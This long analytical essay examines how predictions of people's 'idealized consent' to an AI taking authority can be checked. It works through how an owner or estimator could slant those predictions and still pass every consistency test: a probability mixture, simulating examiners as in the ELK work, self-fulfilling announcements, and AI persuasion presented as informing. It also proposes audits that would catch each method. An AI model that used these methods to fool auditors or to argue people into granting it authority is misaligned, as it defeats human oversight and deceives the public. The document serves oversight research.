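Suppose the honest prediction is that 64% would consent to the twenty-year mandate, but the owner announces 74.8%. The estimator still predicts that 36% would refuse, so the two figures add up to 110.8%. The owner can lower the refusals to 25.2%, but the predictions for cities, towns and the countryside still average 64%. Each change leaves some other answer inconsistent until the owner has changed all of them.

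### A slant that obeys every rule of probability

An owner can't pass the checks by adding the same amount to every answer. Suppose the estimator honestly gives a nurse a 0.6 chance of consenting, a 0.5 chance of wanting to renew the mandate later if she consents, and therefore a 0.3 chance of doing both. If the owner adds 0.15 to all three, they become 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45. This breaks the conditional rule, which requires the third number to equal the product of the first two, because 0.75 × 0.65 is about 0.49. Adding 0.15 would also push an estimate of 0.9 above 1.

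A mixture avoids both problems. Let H be the honest probability distribution, which covers every combination of who would consent, who would renew and what future audits will find. Let Y be a distribution in which everybody consents and renews, while the audits turn out exactly as in H. For every event A, the owner publishes

Q(A) = 0.7 × H(A) + 0.3 × Y(A).

Because H and Y are both probability distributions, Q obeys all the rules of probability: it is never negative, it gives a probability of 1 to any event that is certain to happen, and it adds up correctly over mutually exclusive events. Under Q, a person's chance of consenting changes from p to 0.7p + 0.3.

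| Prediction | Honest | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| City resident consents | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Town resident consents | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Countryside resident consents | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Share of all adults who would consent | 64% | 74.8% |
| Share of all adults who would refuse | 36% | 25.2% |
| Nurse consents, estimated today | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Nurse consents, after a good audit | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Nurse consents, after a bad audit | 0.40 | 0.58 |

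The slanted group figures average 74.8%. If good and bad audits are equally likely, the nurse's later estimates average 0.72, as the expected-evidence condition requires. Her estimate moves by 0.14 either way, so movement is 0.14², or 0.0196, and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average. The conditional rule also holds. Her chance of consenting and renewing is now 0.51, and her chance of renewing if she consents is 0.51 / 0.72, or about 0.71.

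The slant is largest where people are most reluctant. It adds 6 points in the cities, 12 in the towns and 21 in the countryside, where it turns a clear minority into a narrow majority.

The mixture can even make a flawed estimator look more consistent. The original predictions were 71% for "delegating decisions" and 52% for "losing decisions", a gap of 19 points. The mixture changes them to 79.7% and 66.4%, a gap of 13.3 points. It shrinks every gap between two predictions of consent by 30%, and an owner who used only Y would have no gaps left.

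Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, similarly suspect that an AI system trained to pass consistency checks always has some way to cheat, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They argue that in practice people choose between consistent stories partly by other means, such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before.

The mixture implausibly gives a probability of at least 0.3 that every adult in the country consents. The owner can easily fix this. Instead of mixing whole populations, the owner picks each adult independently with probability 0.3, treats those picked as certain to consent, and leaves the rest as they were. Each person's chance of consenting is still 0.7p + 0.3, and the answers still come from a single probability distribution, but unanimity is no longer likely.

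### Limiting the slant to mandates that favour the estimator

The owner can limit the same conversion to mandates that would give the estimator authority. The selected adults then accept every such mandate, and their answers about everything else stay honest.

A slant of this kind can make the prediction for a favoured mandate inconsistent with the prediction for one the owner hasn't slanted. The auditor can keep the terms the same and ask the estimator about a different administrator, such as a rival company's AI. If the estimator predicts 74.8% for its own administration and 64% for the rival's, the owner should explain the difference. This check is only suggestive, since people might really trust one company more.

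Some questions link the predictions for different administrators more closely. Suppose adults must choose one of three options, and the honest shares are 40% for this AI, 35% for the rival's AI and 25% for the present government. Converting 30% of adults to this AI changes the shares to 58%, 24.5% and 17.5%. The total is still 100%, but the slant has lowered two figures that other people can contest with their own data. The more an answer depends on things that outsiders can observe, the harder it is to slant without being noticed. Known refusals provide the most direct link to such observations.

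### Predicting what the examiners would accept

An estimator can have a global slant that nobody chose. Suppose its developers train it on examiners' grades of its predictions. The examiners have no labels, so they reward the predictions they find convincing, and the estimator may learn to predict what the examiners would accept.

Christiano and colleagues studied this problem for the Alignment Research Center, using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they can judge for themselves, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" bases its answers on the predictor's internal information about the vault, so it reports a theft even when the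 robber has tampered with the camera. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe after the same theft.

In the running example, the AI's logs might contain evidence that the hospital software fails during power cuts, a fact the examiners don't know. If adults knew this, 49% would consent. The examiners would reasonably estimate 64% from what they have been told, and an estimator that simulates them would output the same number. If the beliefs it simulates are coherent, its answers pass every hard check.

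If the logs recorded the failures in January, a genuine prediction of consent should have fallen then. If it fell only in March, when the examiners read about the failures, the estimator is probably following the examiners. An auditor can show this only with access to the logs, which the owner controls.

Another test does not need the logs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal by Sam Marks, in which a robber repeatedly puts a screen in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened in both. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth. The Center objects that a small change inside a predictor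 can represent a large change in the world, so it is hard to say which two situations are close enough to compare.

An auditor can avoid that objection by keeping the mandate's terms fixed and changing only how they are described. The auditor writes ten descriptions of a mandate that lets the AI extend its own term, making that clause harder to spot each time. A fully informed adult would know about the clause in all ten cases, so the prediction should stay the same. If the estimator predicts 40% consent for the first nine descriptions and 64% for the tenth, it is probably predicting what the examiners would notice.

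The estimator might still pass by guessing that someone planted the clause. Christiano and colleagues considered training a reporter on tricks one person plays on another, and concluded that it could learn to simulate a person who looks for every trick a person might invent. The reporter would still miss tricks no person would think of. Adding examiners has the same weakness. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the simulator guesses which extra cameras people have installed and predicts what a person would conclude from all of them.

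Christiano and colleagues also found a statistical trace that a human simulator might leave. A person who sees the diamond on camera might think that the vault stopped the robber or that someone tampered with the camera. In their example, the simulator gives each explanation a 25% chance but gives almost no chance to both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49% and a successful defence 1%, and treats them as independent. An auditor could look for the same negative correlation in how a consent estimator explains a favourable poll, which might reflect real acceptance or a misleading dossier. But a simulator that has information about this check can adjust its answers in the opposite direction, and it might then look more consistent than the direct translator.

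They advise training many different reporters and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm the examiners would not have raised is probably not just simulating them. For consent, this means investigating the lowest prediction instead of averaging it with the others. The advice fails if someone has rewarded an estimator for raising alarms, which an opponent of the mandate might do.

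### Applying one disputed procedure consistently

An estimator can also correctly predict what people would say after a particular procedure when there is no good reason to privilege that procedure. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might now regard that change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would regard it as an insight.

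The invented figures in the table show how two ways of informing people about a mandate could differ. One group of adults spends twenty hours with the AI as their tutor, and another spends the same time in a course taught by people.

| Procedure | Would consent | Would afterwards call it the right way to learn about the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 64% | 90% |
| Course taught by people | 49% | 90% |

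An estimator can answer every related question consistently by always assuming that people are informed by the AI tutor, or by always assuming that they are informed by the course. Asking the informed adults which procedure was better doesn't settle which one to assume, because each group prefers its own. Carlsmith calls this kind of self-endorsement "too cheap", since even someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

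Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, used his comparison with charging a watch to challenge philosophers who think people's responses determine what is valuable. They have to explain why only idealized responses should count. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which continues his exchange with Sobel, notes that these philosophers rarely let all our actual responses count. The owner of the AI tutor faces the same challenge. Even if people would consent after the owner's procedure, the owner still has to explain why that procedure matters more than another.

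People could choose the procedure themselves, before anyone knows what result it would give. Carlsmith sees problems with relying on a person's present attitudes, because the person may be torn between several procedures, and their present preference could be a mistake they would later recognize. These problems are serious for a theory of what is ultimately valuable, but they matter less for a mandate, because a country can adopt a fair procedure for informing voters without claiming that it is perfect, as it does with voting rules. Carlsmith also allows that many procedures might lead to similar conclusions. If nine reasonable procedures all predict between 60% and 66%, the choice between them hardly matters.

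Carlsmith also discusses testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. An auditor could have the AI tutor teach one group the case for the mandate and another group the case against it. If most people end up agreeing with whichever side the tutor took, the 64% is better evidence about the tutor than about the mandate. He doesn't think this test is decisive. A person would probably have become attached to a different home town if she had grown up there, but that doesn't make her attachment the result of manipulation. The test would also miss misleading messages that work only because of their content.

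### When the announcement creates the consent

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the outcome. Suppose 20% of adults would accept the AI's administration whatever anyone else does, and another 20% would refuse it whatever anyone else does. The remaining 60% are willing to join only if enough others do. Each has a threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. If the owner publishes a predicted share a in that range, the share who actually consent is

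g(a) = 0.2 + 0.6 × (a − 0.4) / 0.2.

If the owner publishes a prediction a below 40%, the result g(a) is 20%, and if a is above 60%, the result is 80%. A prediction comes true if g(a) = a, which happens at 20%, 50% and 80%. The 50% prediction is unstable because a small error grows with each round of publishing. The table shows what happens if the owner publishes a first prediction and then publishes each result as the next prediction.

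| First prediction | First result | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 47% | 41% | 23% | 20% |
| 51% | 53% | 59% | 77% | 80% |

A two-point difference in the first announcement leads to a sixty-point difference in consent. An honest estimator could announce either 20% or 80% and be right, but an owner who wants the mandate can announce 80% and has no reason to publish the lower figure.

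The 80% prediction can pass all four checks. It can stay the same under every wording, agree with the predictions for individuals, respond properly to new information and match other estimators that take the announcement into account. Even a referendum would confirm it, so comparing the prediction with the actual vote would not expose the problem.

Full information might remove the effect or leave it in place. Some people join because they take the published figure as a sign that the mandate is good, and they would not need that sign if they knew all the facts. Others join because the services work better when most people use them. They would still have that reason if they were fully informed, so 20% and 80% could both be correct predictions of fully informed consent.

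An auditor can ask the estimator what share would consent if the published figure were 20%, 50% or 80%, or if nothing were announced. The answers would show that the result depends on the announcement. The owner could also deposit the prediction with the auditor and keep it secret until people have voted. Secrecy stops the prediction from influencing the vote, but people will still form expectations from polls and conversations. If there are two stable results, somebody has to decide how the public will learn what others intend to do, and the party that wants the authority should not make that decision.

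### Consent that an AI has argued people into

An AI can publish a figure and also talk to the people whose consent it predicts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

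The AI moved people 8.2 points further than members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues they expected to argue best and had been paid to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

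These rates could produce the running example's 64% by persuasion alone. Suppose that 30% of adults favour the mandate and 70% oppose it. If an AI talks to everyone, wins over 48% of the opponents and loses no supporters, support rises to

0.30 + 0.48 × 0.70 = 0.636, or about 64%.

At the human persuaders' rates, support would rise to between 47% and 54%. If the AI instead argued against the mandate and won over 48% of the mandate's supporters, support would fall to about 16%. An AI could therefore make a prediction of 64% come true by arguing for the mandate, or a prediction of 16% by arguing against it.

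This calculation is only an illustration. People might resist giving up control of their hospitals more than they resist changing their minds about an ordinary policy. The ratings also came straight after the conversation, while a vote on a mandate might come weeks later.

The owner could argue that the AI is only informing people. The experiments partly support this, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and its advantage seems to have come from how much it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. But giving people a lot of information for one side doesn't fully inform them, and an AI that can produce five times as much text as its opponents can make its side look better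 supported than it is.

An auditor can require that critics get an equally capable AI, or that everyone in the debate have the same limits on length and speed. Teaching people about the issue beforehand may also help a little, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

### A true prediction without authority

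The last case involves no error or manipulation. The estimator correctly predicts that 64% of adults would consent after a procedure that everyone accepts as fair. All four checks give the right result, but the AI also claims authority.

Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts is one problem for the claim that predicted consent is enough to confer authority. Another is that people might consent to more than one AI. Suppose two companies each propose to run the same hospitals, and each correctly predicts that 64% of adults would accept its AI in place of the present system. At least 28% of adults must belong to both majorities. If the claim were true, both AIs would have authority over the same hospitals, and neither would have a right to exclude the other.

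The owners might agree that authority belongs to whichever AI most people prefer. With three proposals, there may be no such AI, because one majority can prefer the first to the second, another can prefer the second to the third, and another can prefer the third to the first. Someone would then need a rule for choosing, which accurate predictions of consent to each proposal do not provide. Elections have such a rule, and people know it before they vote.

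The AI has a better case for acting on predicted consent when there is no time to ask people, as with Dworkin's unconscious patient. If a flood will reach the hospitals tonight, a well-supported prediction that people would want the AI to take over might justify a few days of emergency control, which would then end unless people approved an extension.

### Which manipulations the checks catch

The table applies the four checks to these cases and to some simpler manipulations, assuming the auditor puts related questions to separate copies of the estimator.

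| What the owner or estimator does | Rewording | Individual and total predictions | Added information | Independent estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only the national figure | Caught if other wordings still give the honest figure | Caught | Caught if later estimates return to the honest figure | Caught if another estimator lacks the slant |
| Publishes the most favourable wording | Caught if the auditor writes the other wordings | Caught if the group questions use other wordings | Missed | Caught if other builders write their own descriptions |
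| Shifts every answer by the mixture | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if another estimator lacks the slant |
| Leaves damaging facts out of the dossier | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone else can list those facts | Caught if other builders gather their own facts |
| Predicts what examiners would accept | Caught if the auditor plants a flaw that the estimator expects examiners to miss | Missed | Caught if logs show that the AI already knew the new facts | Caught if another estimator did not learn from examiners' approval |
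| Applies one disputed procedure consistently | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if another estimator uses a different procedure |
| Announces a prediction that makes itself true | Missed | Missed | Caught if the auditor varies the announced figure | Caught if another estimator predicts the result without the announcement |
| Persuades people while claiming to inform them | Missed | Missed | Caught if an equally capable AI also argues against the mandate | Caught if another estimator assumes a different source of information |
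| Claims authority from a true prediction | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

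## Cases where predicted consent can be compared with real answers

An anchor is a case in which someone can compare a predicted consent with a real person's answer. A single anchor may be enough to expose an owner who shifts every answer toward yes by mixing in predictions that favor yes, a change that can pass every check that looks only at one estimator's own answers. Medicine and politics offer some anchors, although none involves full information. How much a few anchors can show about the answers nobody can check depends on how closely the two are linked.

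### When a few labels settle everything

A hypothetical lamp has ten switches, some of which are wired to it. The lamp is on exactly when an odd number of the wired switches are up. A program predicts whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,024 settings of the switches, and the tester doesn't know which switches are wired.

Write a setting as a string of 0s and 1s, x₁ to x₁₀, and let aᵢ be 1 if switch i is wired and 0 if not. The lamp is then

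f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀,

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Mathematicians call such a function linear. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for whether a program computes one. The tester picks two settings u and v at random and checks that

f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v),

where u + v is the setting with a switch up if it is up in exactly one of u and v. As Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, points out, each test puts only three questions to the program, and nobody has to look at the lamp.

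*Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, shows that for functions like the lamp's, the program's distance from linearity is never larger than its failure rate on random tests. This distance is the share of settings on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. If the program passes 300 random tests, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate at 1% or less with 95% confidence. In that case, its predictions must match some wiring on at least 99% of settings.

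But there are 1,024 possible wirings, and the test cannot distinguish the right one from the rest. Raising one switch at a time and looking at the lamp gives ten labels, which determine the whole wiring and so every other answer. Catching a wrong program takes fewer labels, because any two wirings disagree on exactly half of the settings. Checking the lamp in one random setting exposes a wrong wiring about half the time, and ten such checks miss it roughly once in a thousand.

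However, the tester has to see each switch both up and down. If the tenth switch was stuck down throughout, two wirings would fit everything the tester saw but give different results whenever that switch was up.

Blum and his colleagues also found a way to repair a program that passes, summarized in Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003). To find the right answer for a setting x, the tester picks a random setting r and computes f(x + r) + f(r). If the program matches the right wiring on all but 1% of settings, this answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the program always fails on x.

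Nothing comparable links a prediction about a twenty-year mandate to predictions about smaller ones. Ten numbers are enough to describe the lamp, but describing one person's possible answers to ten mandates takes 1,023 probabilities, one for each combination of yeses and noes except the last. The laws of probability require only that none of these is negative and that their total doesn't exceed one. Even if an auditor knew exactly how the person would answer nine mandates, any prediction for the tenth would still be coherent. To use a label as evidence against other predictions, the auditor has to assume something more, either about how people's answers to different mandates are related or about how the estimator goes wrong.

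### Mandates that people are known to refuse

One such assumption is that a slant is the same for every question. Suppose a survey finds that 2% of adults would accept an AI that could set their taxes without limit and never be removed. The auditor asks the estimator to predict the result. If its unslanted prediction would be 2%, but the owner has made every answer a weighted average of 30% certain consent and 70% the unslanted prediction, it will predict 31.4%.

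| True share who would consent | Slanted prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31.4% | 29.4 |
| 30% | 51% | 21 |
| 64% | 74.8% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 |

Known refusals are therefore much better controls than known acceptances. A mandate that nearly everyone accepts leaves the slant almost no room to show.

The same label can correct the headline. If the true share is p and the prediction is q, the weight of the mixture is

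w = (q − p) / (1 − p) = (0.314 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.3.

Removing that weight from the announced 74.8% gives (0.748 − 0.3) / 0.7, which is the honest 64%.

The auditor has to ask the estimator how people would answer with the information they had in the survey. Otherwise the owner can reply that informed adults would accept the tax mandate too. Even then, the owner can evade the check, because an estimator can be accurate about present opinion and slanted only about idealized consent.

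An AI can also give honest predictions for every mandate that could be put to a survey or a vote, and slant its predictions for the few that nobody can test. Every control then passes, and the slant goes undetected. The auditor can make this harder by choosing controls that would give authority to the same AI, using surveys whose results do not exist yet, and hiding the scored questions among others. But even without inside knowledge, the AI can recognize that a question about twenty years of national administration is unlikely to be a control.

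### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine has the longest experience of acting on predicted consent. When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, a relative often has to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test how accurately relatives can do this by studying people who are still able to decide for themselves. For example, a woman states which treatments she would want if she were in a coma with little chance of recovery, and her husband separately predicts her answers. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites Shalowitz and others (2006), accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives.

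A stranger who always predicts the majority's answer can be about as accurate as someone who knows the patient. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would predict a patient's answer from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that relying on statistics about similar people does not respect the patient's own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's emails, records and interviews.

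Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues have not yet completed a detailed prototype of their personalised patient preference predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they report that two of their critics, Starke and Jox, have helped to build something close to it with other machine-learning methods. That system's mean accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as a relative's or slightly better.

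Other tests have found similar figures. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the held-out choices of simulated patients based on real data. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then stopped improving. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), twenty examples of a person's own decisions hardly helped language models predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same twenty examples was right up to 82% of the time, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

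In one experiment, simulations of 1,052 people built from two-hour interviews matched those people's survey answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives manage, but the 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers predicted correctly. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations were right 68% of the time, which is the same as the figure for relatives. The experiment does give a useful ceiling, since no predictor can be expected to match people's answers more reliably than people match their own.

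Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A model can do this without any insight into individuals by always picking the more popular story, which matches more people's choices than a randomly chosen person's choice does. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that reached 86.7% agreement with its participants. This is evidence of prediction only if the participants answered before seeing the system's suggestions.

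Auditors should apply the same comparisons to an estimator of consent to a mandate. For each person, an auditor can check whether the estimator predicts better than always guessing the majority answer, and how close its accuracy comes to the person's own consistency when asked the same question again.

### Whether a competent person's answer is the right standard

All these accuracy figures come from comparing predictions with answers to hypothetical questions. Earp and colleagues accept that those answers are a substitute, because the wishes of a patient who has lost capacity usually can't be confirmed. She may have left no record, she can't be asked now, and she may die. If she recovers, her wishes may have changed, since a serious illness can change what someone values. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions made from earlier data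 with what those people say shortly before they lose it and after they recover.

Answers given after recovery are the weaker of the two kinds of evidence. A patient's being glad to be alive does not show that she would have agreed to the operation. Similarly, people's approval of an AI's administration in its tenth year would not show that they would have consented to it in its first year.

Researchers also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Schwan asked whether the target is the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose the one that best fits her values, so they would not hold her to a refusal that came only from a fear of needles, as in Enoch's example.

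Predicting people's deeper values instead of their choices is humane, but it weakens the test. Suppose a competent woman says that she would refuse a drip, and the predictor recommends giving her one. The predictor is wrong about her choice, but its makers can say that it is right about her values, and her recorded answer cannot refute them. The owner of a consent estimator could explain away a lost referendum in the same way, by saying that voters acted from fear. The owner should therefore have to state what the estimator is meant to predict before anyone compares its predictions with real answers. If it is meant to predict deeper values, the owner should also have to say which answers would count against a prediction.

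Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that even an accurate prediction would not be enough. A personalized predictor is meant to be based on what the patient has said. If her messages contain a clear view about life support, her family can read them directly and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from the general population while still sounding like her. Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the patient's records and show the family relevant statements word for word.

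Few people have written about living under a superintelligence, so a prediction that a particular farmer would consent to it will almost always be of the kind Marchegiani considers unhelpful, even if it sounds exactly like her.

Sharadin argues in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that a system rewarded only for accuracy does equally well by reporting people's preferences or by making them easier to predict. Scoring the system against answers from people who have talked to it could therefore reward it for influencing them. The answers should come from people it has had no chance to influence. That is easy to arrange for a survey of a few hundred people, but much harder once millions use the system every day.

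### What people say after deliberating

Medical surrogates predict what a patient would say given roughly the information the patient already has. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closer to idealized consent because they record what people say after learning more. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey them again.

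The second survey provides real answers from partly informed people, which can be compared with predictions. A government could hold such a poll on the twenty-year mandate and have the owner deposit predictions for both surveys beforehand. With 500 participants, chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about four points, so the poll could easily distinguish 64% from 49%.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a 2017 poll in which South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered before receiving information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session.

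For each of six models, the researchers created 498 agents from the records of real people in the first survey. They chose these people to match the panel in age, sex and starting opinions. Each agent received the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

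| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

Initial support in five of the six models differed significantly from the panel's. Information then raised the panel's support by 2.3 points, but lowered the agents' support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. Discussion did not change the panel's support, but shifted support in some of the models by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel favoured resuming it. Predicting that the panel's first answer would not change would have been accurate to within 2.3 points throughout.

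The debates also had little effect on the agents' final positions. In another version, agents spoke for three rounds without seeing anyone else's contributions, and each model's final share was within nine points of its share after a real exchange. When the researchers attributed an argument to the agent's own earlier turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides, but far fewer switched when the same argument came from another participant. A transcript in which simulated citizens listen politely and change their minds is therefore poor evidence that real citizens would do the same.

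The comparison has limits. Five facts about a person may be too few to predict a view on nuclear power, and a few summaries are much less information than the panel received. The measure also leaves out people who chose neither side, so the panel's share could have stayed steady while many people made up their minds. Still, anyone who simulates informed consent from a census would have little more information than this. In a separate test against Korean national surveys, giving the simulated citizens full life stories brought their answers no closer to the public's than four demographic facts did.

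When asked directly about the real poll, without playing a citizen, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel, so recall of the outcome does not seem to have affected the simulations. It would have ruined a test of direct predictions, though, because a model could have scored perfectly by recalling the outcome, so an auditor needs polls that have not happened yet.

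### When an AI does the informing

Deliberative polls can also be a standard for judging how an AI informs people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A random quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed policy proposals. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and half of the twelve topics concerned AI chatbots. Unlike the AI in the persuasion experiments, these models were not told to change anyone's mind.

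The proposals that gained support after the conversations tended to be those that had gained support in the deliberative polls. This held for both the American political questions and the chatbot questions, and an association at least this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time or less. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. Discussing the proposals with the AI therefore seems to have moved opinion in roughly the same direction as deliberation had.

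One difference was that deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left the gap about the same. One possible reason is that people meet others who disagree with them in a deliberative poll, but not when talking alone with a chatbot.

The correlation offers only limited reassurance about a claimed mandate, because adding the same amount to every change doesn't affect it. Suppose deliberation moves support for three proposals by +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, and talking to an AI moves it by +0.9, +0.4 and −0.1. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the AI leaves support for every proposal 0.4 points higher than deliberation does. An auditor should also compare the average changes, particularly for proposals that would give the AI more authority.

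Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match deliberative polls, and they point out that similar changes can come about in very different ways. Their comparison is relevant to whether an AI teaches people fairly, but it doesn't show whether the AI can predict what those people will decide.

### From partly informed to fully informed consent

The people in these studies were deciding about treatments, taxes and reactors, which other people had experienced and whose risks critics could explain. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, and the experts who briefed a panel on one would understand it less well than it understood them. After a weekend with those experts, the panel would still be far from fully informed.

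An auditor might still learn something by measuring how the estimator's accuracy changes as people get more information. The auditor would randomly assign people to receive different amounts of information about the same mandate, since those who volunteer for, say, a three-month assembly may differ from those who answer a survey. The estimator would predict each group's answer in advance.

| Information | Predicted consent | Observed consent | Error in points |
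|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 1 |
| One hour with the dossier | 41% | 38% | 3 |
| A weekend with experts and critics | 50% | 44% | 6 |
| A three-month citizens' assembly | 56% | 47% | 9 |
| Full information | 64% | Unknown | Unknown |

This estimator is nearly right about uninformed people but gets worse with each step, so it seems to overstate how much learning about the mandate wins people over. The observed rises are also shrinking, from eight points to six to three. Reaching 64% would take another 17 points from information people still hadn't learned after three months, and the owner should be able to say what that information is. An estimator that was off by only a point or two in every other row would be much more credible in the last.

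There should be many rows, because an estimator can match the real answer at one stage and miss it at the next. In the Shin-Kori test, Qwen-3.8-flash's agents began 32 points above the real panel. They were only two points above it after reading the summaries, and 16 points below it after discussion. An auditor who stopped at the middle stage would have concluded that information had made the model accurate, but its agents had moved 28 points, in the opposite direction from the panel. Predictions of how answers change from one level to the next are therefore worth scoring separately from predictions of the answers at each level.

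Even if the AI's predictions are accurate for many rows, its prediction for the last row may be wrong. Opinion may not change smoothly as people learn more, and one fact about the mandate, perhaps known only to the AI, could reverse a majority that had been stable through a week, a month and a year of study. If critics of the idea are right that some mandates have no single fully informed verdict, the last row has no correct entry for those mandates.

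The owner's incentives also change between the rows. Every prediction except the last, which assumes full information, risks an embarrassing comparison with what people actually say. The auditor can conceal how far the polling will go, so a prediction about a year-long assembly might still be compared with the results of a real one. The auditor can't credibly threaten to test a prediction about what people would say with full information about a superintelligence.
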